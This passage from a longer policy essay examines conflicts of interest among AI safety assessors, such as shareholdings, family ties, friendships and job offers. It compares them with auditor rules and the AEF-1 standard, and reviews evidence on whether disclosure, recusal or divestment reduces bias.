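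Researchers could also check whether results bunch just below thresholds, as the pollution readings in Gujarat did. They would list every numerical result that a developer had compared with a threshold, then count how many of the close ones fell on each side. If a close result is equally likely to land on either side, a single 1.97 against a threshold of 2 is not evidence of bias. Five out of five just below would happen by chance about 3% of the time, and eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time.

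Bunching can also have innocent causes. A developer might deliberately set a threshold slightly above its current models so that it gets a warning soon. The list would also have to include every indicator the developer calculated. A list of only the indicators below the threshold will look biased even if each number is right, and one that omits near misses will look better than it should. Many verdicts are only words, such as "low", and can't be counted this way.

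Scoring past forecasts avoids some of these problems, because the forecasts can be compared with what eventually happened. Assessors could give probabilities for relatively minor events, such as outsiders finding a way around a safeguard within six months or the next model exceeding a certain score. "Very low risk" is too vague to score, and checking it could mean waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose assessors give each of twenty bad outcomes a 10% chance. If they are right, about two should happen. If six happen, the forecasts were probably too optimistic, since six or more would occur only about 1% of the time if 10% were right and the events were independent.

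A test of whether shares were responsible would need people without shares to forecast the same events from the same information. Anthropic already has some suitable forecasts, because its November decision rested partly on what it expected from future models. METR could not publish the forecasts Anthropic shared with it, but Anthropic could have an outsider keep a dated copy and score them once those models exist.

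## Family, friendship and the next job

A study comparing assessors who own shares with assessors who don't would have trouble classifying a woman who owns none but whose husband owns $6 million worth. She would lose if the share price fell, much as an owner would. Affection, loyalty and the hope of a job can also give an assessor a stake, each in a different way.

Suppose an outside evaluator who owns no shares is assessing a developer's new model. Her husband works for the developer and holds the $6.0 million in shares. If her report delays the launch and the share price falls 5%, the household loses $300,000. She presumably also wants him to be happy, but the money alone would give her a conflict of interest.

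Suppose the shares belong to her brother, who doesn't share his money with her. Her own finances don't change if the price falls, but she cares about him. If she minds his losing a dollar half as much as losing one herself, his $300,000 loss feels like losing $150,000 of her own. Nobody can measure that fraction, which might be close to zero for siblings who no longer speak.

Friendship with a developer can bias an assessor even if he owns no shares. If her former housemate leads the team that built the model, she would find it unpleasant to write that his work is dangerous, and their mutual friends would hear about it. This loyalty depends on who did the work, so she might go easy on his model but not on another team's at the same company. She also trusts him. If a test gives an alarming result and he tells her a bug caused it, she may take his word for it, whereas she would have asked a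 stranger to show her the bug.

Finally, suppose she knows nobody at the developer but has an unanswered job offer from it. She earns $200,000 a year at a nonprofit, and the job would pay $1 million a year in salary and shares, a difference of $3.2 million over four years. If she thinks an alarming report would make the developer ten percentage points more likely to withdraw the offer, her expected loss from writing one is $320,000. The household's expected loss on her husband's shares would be only $30,000 if the report had a 10% chance of causing the 5% fall.

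A future manager, like a current one, may take offence at a critical paragraph in a safety assessment even if it has no effect on the share price. But the prospect of a job offer could also make an evaluator harsher, since finding a problem might impress a company that wants to hire tough critics.

These ties also differ in whether they can be removed. The husband can sell his shares and the evaluator can turn down the job, but no one can remove the tie to a brother, so someone else has to do that assessment.

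### The rule for company auditors

Auditors have the same kinds of ties, and American regulators have written detailed rules about them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2021) does not accept an auditor as independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. Its rule (17 CFR 210.2-01) also gives a deliberately incomplete list of situations that breach this standard.

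Members of the audit team may not own even one of the client's shares, bonds or options. The ban also covers everyone who supervises the audit, up to the accounting firm's chief executive, and the other partners in the lead partner's office. It extends to the immediate family of all these people, meaning a spouse or equivalent and any dependants. Everyone covered may keep an ordinary holding in a diversified fund that owns the client's shares. Someone who inherits shares in the client generally has 30 days to get rid of them.

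Close family also includes parents, siblings and grown-up children. These relatives may own shares in the client as long as they don't control it or hold more than 5% of it. But the auditor is not independent if a close relative has a job at the client that influences its accounts, or had one during the period under audit.

Auditors who want to work for a client face a cooling-off period. Before a member of the audit team can take a job overseeing the client's financial reports, the accounting firm generally has to complete one annual audit without her. If the client hires her sooner, the firm no longer counts as independent of that client. An employee of the client can join the accounting firm without waiting, but she can't take part in or influence the audit of any period when she worked for the client.

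The rule also requires firms that audit more than 500 registered companies to make staff promptly report job negotiations with a client. The firm must then take them off that client's audit immediately and review the work they have already done on it.

The table applies the rule to the four examples, as if the evaluator were auditing the developer's accounts.

| Tie | Result under the auditor rule |
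|---|---|
| Husband with $6.0 million in shares | She can't work on the audit, and couldn't if he had one share |
| Brother with $6.0 million in shares | She can, unless his job influences the accounts |
| Former housemate at the client | No specific ban, so the general standard decides |
| Pending job offer | A large firm must take her off the audit and review her work |

The brother's case looks the strangest. At the early December price, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $80 billion, far more than any founder owned, so the limit on relatives' shares would almost never matter at a company of that size. In practice, the rule would depend on the brother's job. Anyone adapting it to AI would have to decide which jobs correspond to keeping the accounts, and training the model, testing it and writing its Risk Report are obvious candidates. A brother in sales would then be no obstacle however many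 shares he had, which seems too lenient when a finding about one model could cost him $300,000.

Friendships are harder to regulate because they have no legal definition and nobody keeps a register of them. Regulators sometimes act on them anyway. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two audits. In one, a partner had become too friendly with the client's finance chief. In the other, a partner had a romantic relationship with the client's chief accounting officer.

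### Ties that people in AI have disclosed

The auditor rule doesn't apply to people who assess AI models, but some people and organisations in the field have described their ties publicly.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy disclosed with the grant that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

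OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, so nobody owned shares in it, and a disclosure rule that covered only equity would not have required anyone to disclose anything.

Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, where she is president. In 2023, when Karnofsky was considering work on AI safety standards, a reader of an online forum asked how he would handle the conflict of interest. He answered that she had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, though the pledge wasn't legally binding, and that she had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict. He said he might only give advice, without formal powers, or decide that he couldn't work on standards at all.

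Karnofsky also expected a lot of advice on standards to come from people who worked for AI companies. He thought their conflict was more direct than his, but that this could not mean excluding them from the discussion. This seems right for a discussion, where others can weigh what each person says, but it is a weaker argument for letting the same people make the final decision. The auditor rule would treat his wife's shares as his own, and a pledge to give them away would make no difference until she had done so.

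Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, as the newsletter writer Gyges notes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). None of these disclosures shows that a relationship changed a decision, and Open Philanthropy might have made the same grant to strangers.

The funder's current rules cover friendship more explicitly than the auditor rule does. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list relevant relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update the list at least yearly. The funder's lawyers can then recommend telling the grant's other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. A former housemate who was still a close friend would be on the list. The lists go to the lawyers, though, and the reader who questioned Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy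 had generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in 2017.

METR has also written, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It said it was working out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some staff of AI companies. Sharing a building could help an evaluator hear about a problem early, but it could also make publishing that problem more awkward, because the evaluator will keep seeing the same people.

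### Moving between companies and evaluators

An evaluator on METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which links to METR's own disclosures. The checklist for AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations, includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer. METR answered no, which was accurate because the question doesn't cover a job that someone might take later.

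The auditor rule would have required a large accounting firm to take that person off the work and recheck what they had done. But the talks did not necessarily soften anything. Several people contributed to METR's overall estimate for October, and it was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own public wording in August.

An evaluator without a job offer from a developer may still hope for one. Few nonprofits can match what developers pay in shares, so a job at a developer is an obvious next step for someone who is good at testing models. A cooling-off period would weaken the incentive to write friendly reports, because evaluators would have to wait before taking such a job. It might also discourage people from becoming evaluators, especially early in their careers, when a year's wait would set them back most.

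People also move from companies to evaluators. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR two weeks after leaving Anthropic, to help show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. Josh Engels left Google around the same time. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) describes both as moving into independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems.

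Another of Bak-Coleman's examples is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. Bak-Coleman considers this a glaring gap, since journals routinely ask about the recent past. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before submission.

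Some careers also include work for a funder. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, an organisation in the AI Evaluator Forum, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*).

A former employee could be biased in either direction. She may still own vested shares, have friends at the company, and be judging safeguards she helped design. Or she may have left in protest and want to prove she was right to go. Benton believes that AI companies are on track to impose unprecedented risk on society and that humanity may not survive. These views don't suggest leniency toward a developer. But a person can distrust a company and still trust former colleagues there, and Benton writes sympathetically about safety researchers at these companies, who want to do right by the world and feel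 trapped in a race.

The auditor rule would let such a person join an evaluator immediately but bar her from assessing any period when she worked for the developer. This works well enough for accounts, which cover one year at a time. Models are harder to divide by date, because each one builds on earlier work. A researcher who left a developer in August might find her own code in the model it releases the following spring. An evaluator could bar her from assessing anything she had helped to build, but she might be the person who best understands its weaknesses.

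### How much friendship affects oversight

Company boards provide some evidence on whether friendship weakens oversight, since directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive and set their pay. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied the boards of America's 100 largest companies between 1996 and 2005. The conventional standard, which looks for financial and family ties, classed 87% of the boards as independent. When Hwang and Kim also counted social ties between directors and the chief executive, such as having attended the same university, served in the military or come from the same region, only 62% were independent.

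Compared with boards that passed only the conventional test, boards that passed both paid their chief executives less, linked pay more closely to performance and were more likely to replace a chief executive who performed badly. The last result is the most relevant to safety assessment, because directors who dismiss someone for poor performance have to accept an unwelcome conclusion about a person they may like.

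Hwang and Kim measured shared backgrounds rather than friendship. Two graduates of the same university may never have met, so the effect of real friendship could be larger than the results suggest. But nobody assigned directors to companies at random. A powerful chief executive might get congenial people onto the board and also extract high pay, in which case the executive's power would partly explain both the friendships and the pay.

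The board study is still better evidence about long relationships than the valuation experiment, in which advisers had at most a few minutes to get to know their clients. But we can't use it to estimate how far a friendship would shift someone's assessment of a model's danger.

### Whether the field is too small for strict rules

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because of its social ties but also because of its size, its funding and its lack of authority over the company. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff were held to the standards for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and the managers who control the accountant's career should not have such a history with the client's managers either. Gyges praises METR for being open about its ties but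 wants it to hire an accounting firm to review them publicly.

The auditor rule supports Gyges on managers, because it covers the whole chain of command above the audit team. On friends, Gyges goes further than the rule's specific bans. The rule does not list past romances or shared houses, so those cases would depend on what a reasonable investor thought, although the Ernst & Young case suggests regulators would object to the closest ties. METR's statement also refers to "some" of its staff, who may not be the people who assess their friends' employers. With about 35 employees, however, METR has little room to reassign people.

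One counterargument is that very few people can do the work, and many of them know each other because they studied and worked in the same few places. Conflict rules in the field already make some allowance for this. Coefficient Giving considers whether reasonable alternative reviewers are available when it decides how to handle a conflict. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators with deep technical expertise who "disclose and mitigate" potential conflicts, which is a lower bar than having no conflicts.

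An expert with friends at the developer is a better assessor than an independent outsider only if the bias from friendship is smaller than the advantage from expertise. Suppose a model has a hidden danger that a capable outsider who knows nobody in AI would miss 40% of the time, and an expert with no ties to the developer would miss 20% of the time. If friendship adds ten percentage points to the expert's error rate, the expert misses the danger 30% of the time and is still better than the outsider. If it adds 25 points, the expert misses it 45% of the time and the outsider is better.

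This argument is more convincing for old friendships than for the other ties. At any one time, few evaluators are married to a developer's staff or negotiating a job with the developer, so an evaluation organization can replace those people without losing most of its team. Even friendships don't always require an exception, since someone with close friends at Anthropic may have none at Google DeepMind and could assess Google DeepMind's models instead.

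Developers can also choose evaluators from outside one circle of friends. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as evaluators alongside METR, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A large consulting firm probably has fewer social ties to Anthropic's researchers, though it may have more commercial ones.

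In the example, a developer could use both the expert and the outsider. If they worked separately and their errors were unrelated, both would miss the danger only 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4). If the second assessor missed it every time the first one did, that figure would go back up to 30%. Getting the lower figure depends on choosing people who don't share friends and assumptions, which may be difficult. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Bak-Coleman points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator.

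## Disclosure and what it achieves

Outsiders know about most of these ties only because someone disclosed them. Disclosure means telling readers or decision-makers about a conflict of interest, and it is much easier than finding another assessor. But it doesn't remove the conflict, so it helps only if the people who are told can use the information sensibly.

### What other fields ask people to disclose

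Many medical journals use a disclosure form written by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Authors first list everyone who supported the work itself, however long ago. They then list other relevant interests from the past 36 months, such as grants, consulting fees, patents and shares. *PNAS* asks about the past 48 months. These look-back periods exist because a relationship can matter after the payments stop. For example, a consultant who has finished one project may still hope for another.

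Research institutions collect similar information from their own staff. Under Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual*, an investigator has a significant financial interest in a listed company if the value of her shares plus what the company paid her over the previous twelve months exceeds $5,000. At the early December price, 42 Anthropic shares would exceed that threshold. Interests held by a spouse, registered partner or dependent child also count. The University of Denver's *ORSP 03 Conflict of Interest in Research* (2026) defines related parties much more broadly, including siblings and their spouses and children.

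Auditors disclose their relationships with a client to its audit committee, which can ask questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the American rule. Before accepting a client, and every year afterwards, an audit firm must describe in writing every relationship that could reasonably bear on its independence. It must also discuss the possible effects and confirm that it is independent.

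AI conferences ask authors for some financial disclosure, though less than medical journals do. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has required authors since 2020 to state who funded their work and whether they have competing financial interests outside it. Conferences also collect the names of authors' recent employers, mainly to prevent people from reviewing a colleague's paper, but they don't show this information to readers.

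### What AI developers leave out

A system card can be as technical as a research paper and several times as long, but developers don't usually include a statement of the authors' financial interests. For example, Anthropic reported how its sixteen survey respondents judged Opus 4.6, but not how many shares they held.

Readers can guess that most of the sixteen respondents held shares in Anthropic. A sentence saying so would therefore add very little, and the same sentence would appear in every system card the company published. The amounts would be more useful. Anthropic could group respondents by the value of their holdings and report each group's answers. Sixteen people are too few to show much, but the results would accumulate over several models. To protect privacy, an outsider could hold the individual figures and publish only the totals.

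Even the dollar value of an assessor's stake would be an imperfect guide to bias. The share of their wealth that depends on the company is probably more relevant, but few employees would want to tell their colleagues that.

METR, an outside evaluator, has gone further by promising to remove conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Under its policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff are to write down the full details of any conflict and imagine publishing them. The conflict matters if a reasonable outsider who read those details would "have materially less trust in the assessment".

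This test can catch a close friendship or an awkward former job that nobody thought to put on a form. However, METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think. Forensic experts recognised bias in their profession but not in themselves, so people who apply such a test to their own conflicts will probably judge themselves too leniently.

### What AEF-1 covers

AEF-1 is the main attempt to make AI evaluators' disclosures uniform. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with their results. The forum's September 2026 letter lists work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early examples of AEF-1's use.

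Most of the standard is about whether the evaluator can do the job properly. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its conditions:

- **Access.** The evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
- **Resources.** The evaluator has enough time for a thorough assessment and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.
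- **Analytic autonomy.** The evaluator decides what to examine, which methods to use and how to present the results.
- **Transparency.** The evaluator explains its methods.

These conditions matter for bias because a developer can influence an honest evaluator's findings by limiting what she sees. An evaluator who gets three days with a model may report no serious problem only because she ran out of time.

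The rules on conflicts of interest take up a smaller part of the document. Section 2.2 requires that the system provider (the developer of the model under test) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The more specific items that follow include one on equity stakes that a provider's competitor holds in the evaluator, and one on whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

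The standard also covers direct equity held by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependant, so the evaluator whose husband holds $6.0 million in shares would have to disclose them. Section 2.4 would not require her to withdraw from the evaluation. If the shares belonged to her brother, no specific item would cover them.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

In November 2026, Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's members for their ties to the AI industry, and some people involved pointed to AEF-1 as an answer. Bak-Coleman published a second post on 3 December, arguing that the standard is full of loopholes.

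In the post's invented example, a man co-founds an AI company with his sister, then gives her his shares and leaves to start an organisation that evaluates AI. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation of the company, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. He worries about losing the job and about not being invited back, so he writes a favourable report. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

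Bak-Coleman is right that the checklist misses past jobs and job offers, as the METR examples showed, because it asks only about people who "simultaneously work for" the provider or a competitor. Bak-Coleman also points to Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to GPT-4o's system card. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.

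But the general sentence in section 2.4 has no time limit. A pending job offer from the developer is a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, so an evaluator following that sentence would disclose it, as METR did. The gap is therefore more in the checklist than in the standard as a whole. It is still worth closing, because people are more likely to remember a conflict when a form has a specific question about it, and a reader who sees reassuring answers in the checklist may not look elsewhere for an exception.

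Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1's specific items don't cover siblings, but AEF-1 is not unusually lax about relatives. Berkeley Lab's definition also stops at partners and dependent children. The University of Denver's goes further, as does *ET Section 100* from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American listed companies. *ET Section 100* treats independence as impaired if someone on the audit team knows that a close relative has a financial interest in the client that is material to the relative. The brother's $6.0 million would probably meet that test, although the SEC's rule would allow it.

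Requiring AI evaluators to disclose only the holdings they know about would work well. An evaluator can't force an adult sibling to reveal their investments, and a holding she doesn't know about can't sway her. A question such as "Do you know of any parent, sibling or close friend with a large stake in this company?" would be easy to answer, though evaluators would still have to judge which friends to include, because people define "close" differently.

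Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling the assessor that tests its model, but it doesn't bar a rival developer from controlling that assessor. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

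A rival's stake in an evaluator is unusual because it could make the evaluator too harsh. Goodfire would presumably also like OpenAI to hire it again, which could make it too lenient. A reader told about both interests would know that the assessment could be biased, but not in which direction.

Bak-Coleman objects that the people who fund an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The clause on control doesn't cover this, because a donor who owns shares in a developer is not the developer. The general sentence about relevant conflicts might cover it, but an evaluator may not know what its donors own. For example, METR's website names many of its funders, but some of them are funds that pool money from many people.

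A donor's shares in an AI developer matter more when the evaluator relies heavily on that donor. A donor could close a programme by withdrawing 30% of the budget, but not by withdrawing 0.5%. A workable rule might require evaluators to ask each funder that provides more than, say, 5% of the budget whether it has a substantial stake in a developer, and to publish the answer or the refusal.

An evaluator may fear that a developer won't invite it back after a harsh report. Bak-Coleman correctly says that AEF-1 can't address this fear, but better disclosure couldn't do much about it either. Nearly every evaluator that relies on a developer's cooperation has the same fear, so disclosing it would not help a reader tell one report from another.

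Some of the broader complaints are weaker. Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1's 19 pages with the medical editors' policy of about one page, but AEF-1 also covers access, computing power and methods. The complaint that AEF-1 ignores existing research on conflicts of interest is more serious. Bak-Coleman found that nearly all of its 39 references were about AI and about a third were self-citations. Look-back periods are so common elsewhere that checking a few journals' policies would have turned one up.

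Two days after the post, the Forum had not replied, as far as is known. It had written in September that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluators effective. Adding a few questions about past jobs, consulting, job talks, siblings and large donors would address most of the objections. The questions wouldn't exclude anyone, which matters because Charnock and colleagues think banning everyone with a past connection to a developer would be impractical in such a small field.

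Using AEF-1 is also voluntary. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors of AI companies should have to disclose their financial relationships. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, so this rule could bind their own employers, though an established auditing industry could also bring those employers more work.

### How far to discount a disclosed conflict

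Even if a report fully discloses that the assessor owns shares in the company, the reader still has to decide how much less to believe her.

Before reading the report, the reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a model is below a danger threshold. An unbiased assessor says "below" 90% of the time when the model is below the threshold and 20% of the time when it isn't. For a biased assessor, these rates are 95% and 50%.

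If the assessor is unbiased, the chance that the model is below the threshold and she says so is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The chance that it is above and she wrongly says "below" is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The probability that a "below" verdict is correct is then 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06) = 91%. For the biased assessor, it is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.15) = 82%.

| Verdict | Confidence that it is right, unbiased assessor | Confidence that it is right, biased assessor |
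|---|---|---|
| "Below" | 91% | 82% |
| "Above" | 77% | 81% |

The drop from 91% to 82% doubles the chance that a model judged safe is actually dangerous, from about 9% to 18%.

An "above" verdict is slightly more convincing from the biased assessor, because she gives a false alarm on only 5% of safe models, compared with 10% for her unbiased colleague. This is a reason to take warnings from shareholders seriously, such as those that Anthropic and OpenAI staff gave in November 2026. But it depends on the kind of bias. If her stake made her miss dangers without making her false alarms rarer, an "above" verdict from her would deserve only 68% confidence.

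The reader could do this calculation only because the example supplied the error rates. In a real disclosure, the reader would learn that the assessor owns shares, and perhaps how many, but not that she passes half of all dangerous models. Owning shares might not have affected her at all. If the reader thinks she is equally likely to have the biased or the unbiased error rates, the reader should be 86% confident in a "below" verdict. That is about five points too low if she is unbiased and four too high if she is biased. Disclosure would be much more useful alongside a study measuring the typical bias.

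Discounting a biased assessment also can't recover information that the assessor missed. The biased assessor still passes half of the dangerous models, and a sceptical reader doesn't know which half. If a second, unbiased assessor works separately and also says "below", confidence rises from 82% to 95%, provided the two assessors' errors are unrelated. Disclosure is most valuable when it leads someone to order a second assessment. A member of the public reading a system card can't order one, but a board or a regulator may be able to.

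### Whether readers discount at all

Experiments on expert readers have given mixed results. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated source of funding. Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when they read that a company had paid for the trial, and the drop was about as large for rigorous trials as for weak ones.

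Leslie John and colleagues (2019) tested whether disclosure changes real peer reviewers' ratings in *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review*. Over several years, a medical journal randomly gave some reviewers the authors' disclosures and withheld them from others. Seeing the disclosures made no difference to how reviewers rated the nearly 1,500 manuscripts in the experiment.

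The reviewers had the full manuscripts, so they may have felt able to judge the work directly, while the doctors had only a summary and an obvious cue about funding. Readers of AI safety reports could make either mistake. A technical reviewer who has checked the calculations may ignore the assessor's shares, even though that check would not reveal a biased choice of tests. A journalist may dismiss the whole report because of the shares. A better reader would discount the error counts from the virology trial very little, because the result was far from the threshold, and would discount the staff survey much more.

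### What disclosure does to the person who discloses

Disclosure can also change the advice itself. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars more closely, sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. Some of the participants whose advisers earned more from high estimates were told how their adviser was paid.

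Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest was undisclosed and about $24 when it was disclosed. Participants discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than participants who weren't told about the conflict, while their advisers earned more.

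Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for why advisers may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may be offsetting how much they expect the other person to discount their advice. They may also feel that exaggerating is fair because the other person has been warned.

The first explanation probably applies only weakly to safety assessments. An adviser estimating the value of a jar of coins can just name a higher figure, but an assessor who writes a detailed report has to produce evidence that colleagues may check. The effect should be larger where she gives only an opinion, as in a survey with a box for "<50% chance". The second explanation is more worrying because it could affect someone who has no intention of exaggerating. After disclosing her shares, she might search a little less hard for problems. However, the advisers in the experiment were strangers playing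 for small sums, with no reputation to protect and no professional duty to the people they advised.

The effect of disclosure seems to depend on advisers' sense of professional duty. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could make advice less biased in medical settings, where advisers had a strong norm of putting the patient first, but could make it worse in financial settings, where the norm of putting the client first was weaker. It isn't clear which setting an AI company resembles more. Many safety staff took the job because they worry about the dangers of AI, but they have no individual patient to put first and no professional body that can expel them.

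### The pressure on the person who receives it

A disclosure can make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had people choose between two lotteries, one clearly better. An adviser recommended the worse one and would get a bonus if they chose it. People who learned about the adviser's interest trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. Turning it down would have felt like accusing the adviser of dishonesty, and some people also felt pressure to help the adviser get the bonus.

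The pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone else, when people chose in private, or when they could change their minds later. A stranger reading a system card at home is in much the same position as the people who chose in private, so this finding gives little reason to keep shareholdings out of published documents.

It applies much better to meetings inside a company. Suppose a senior colleague says, "I should mention that I own a lot of shares, but I honestly think this model is fine." An embedded evaluator then can't disagree without seeming to doubt the colleague's honesty in front of people she will see again. A company could avoid this by circulating a written list of interests before the meeting and collecting everyone's risk estimates privately before anyone speaks.

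### When disclosure leads people to avoid conflicts

In the most encouraging experiments, reported in Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could accept or decline a payment arrangement that rewarded them for misleading the person they advised. When advisers knew that the other person would learn of this conflict of interest, more of them declined the arrangement, and the advice improved. This also happened when disclosure was voluntary, apparently because advisers liked being able to say that they had no conflict.

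Outside evaluators can often sell their shares, refuse consulting work from a developer or put off job talks until a report is finished. If AEF-1's checklist included a question about job talks, some evaluators would probably postpone them so they could truthfully answer "no". A look-back period would take longer to change behavior, since nobody can undo last year's job, but it might make people consider next year's evaluations before accepting a consulting contract. Neither measure would reveal that an evaluator privately hopes the developer will offer her work after the report is published.

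An assessor at Anthropic has much less choice about having a conflict of interest. The company pays her partly in shares, and the lock-up prevents her from selling most of them for now. If a new rule made her declare her holding in every safety assessment, she would still have the conflict. The experiment with the coins may therefore be a better guide to what she would do than the one in which advisers could refuse the money.

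## Recusal, divestment and paying assessors in cash

An assessor who discloses her shares in the company still owns them, but three remedies go further. Recusal keeps her out of any assessment that the shares could influence, though she keeps them. Divestment means selling the shares or giving them away, which ends the conflict and lets her continue assessing the model. The third remedy is to pay her in cash instead of shares from the day she joins, so that she never owns any.

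The employee with 50,000 shares may need recusal, divestment and cash pay together. If Anthropic started paying her entirely in cash tomorrow, she would still own $6.0 million of stock. If she sold every share but her pay still included stock, she would have a new stake by the next vesting date. To end the conflict for good, she would have to sell her shares and stop receiving new ones, and she should stay off assessments until she had done both.

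Selling is harder for an assessor than for most employees. American law generally bars insiders from trading on important information that the public doesn't have, and an assessor who has just seen an alarming test result may have such information, so she has to sell before the results come in. She could sign a plan that fixes her sales in advance, but such a plan normally protects an ordinary employee only if she waits at least 30 days before the first sale, and Anthropic's lock-up still limits how much she can sell.

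### The American law for officials

US federal law is much stricter with government employees, including those who test AI models. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, an official who works "personally and substantially" on a particular matter commits a crime if she knows that the matter could affect her financial interests. Prosecutors don't have to show that the interest changed her decision. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if she broke the law wilfully.

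The law treats the interests of an official's spouse, minor children and business partners as her own. It does the same for any organisation where she is an employee, director or trustee, and for anyone with whom she is negotiating a job. An official testing a developer's model would have to stop once she began negotiating a job with that developer, even if she owned no shares in it.

Shares owned by an official's brother don't count under this statute. They could still fall under a separate ethics rule, under which officials should consider recusing themselves when a reasonable person would question their impartiality.

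Small holdings are exempt. When a matter directly involves a listed company, the limit has long been $15,000 of its shares, counting those held by the official, her spouse and her minor children together. That is about 125 Anthropic shares at the early December price. Holdings in diversified funds are exempt whatever their size.

An agency can also waive the ban if the official fully discloses the interest beforehand and the person who appointed her decides in writing that it is too small to be likely to affect her work. For members of advisory committees, the agency can instead decide that its need for their expertise outweighs the conflict. In 2025 the White House gave waivers to David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who had sold many of his investments but kept others. Waivers make a strict rule workable when expertise is scarce, but they leave the decision to an official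 who may badly want the expert's help.

Officials who must sell assets can postpone capital gains tax if they move the money into government bonds or diversified funds. An employee of an AI company cannot postpone the tax this way, so a rule that made her sell shares she had acquired cheaply could leave her with a large tax bill.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, became chair of the British government's AI taskforce in 2023 and agreed to divest his personal holdings in companies building AI models. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which tests those companies' models. The arrangement addressed Hogarth's financial stake, but selling shares does not remove any friendships or opinions a person formed as an investor.

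### How three evaluators handle the same conflict

Outside evaluators write their own conflict-of-interest rules. The simplest is in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in an organisation from evaluating it. The published version sets no minimum amount and doesn't mention relatives.

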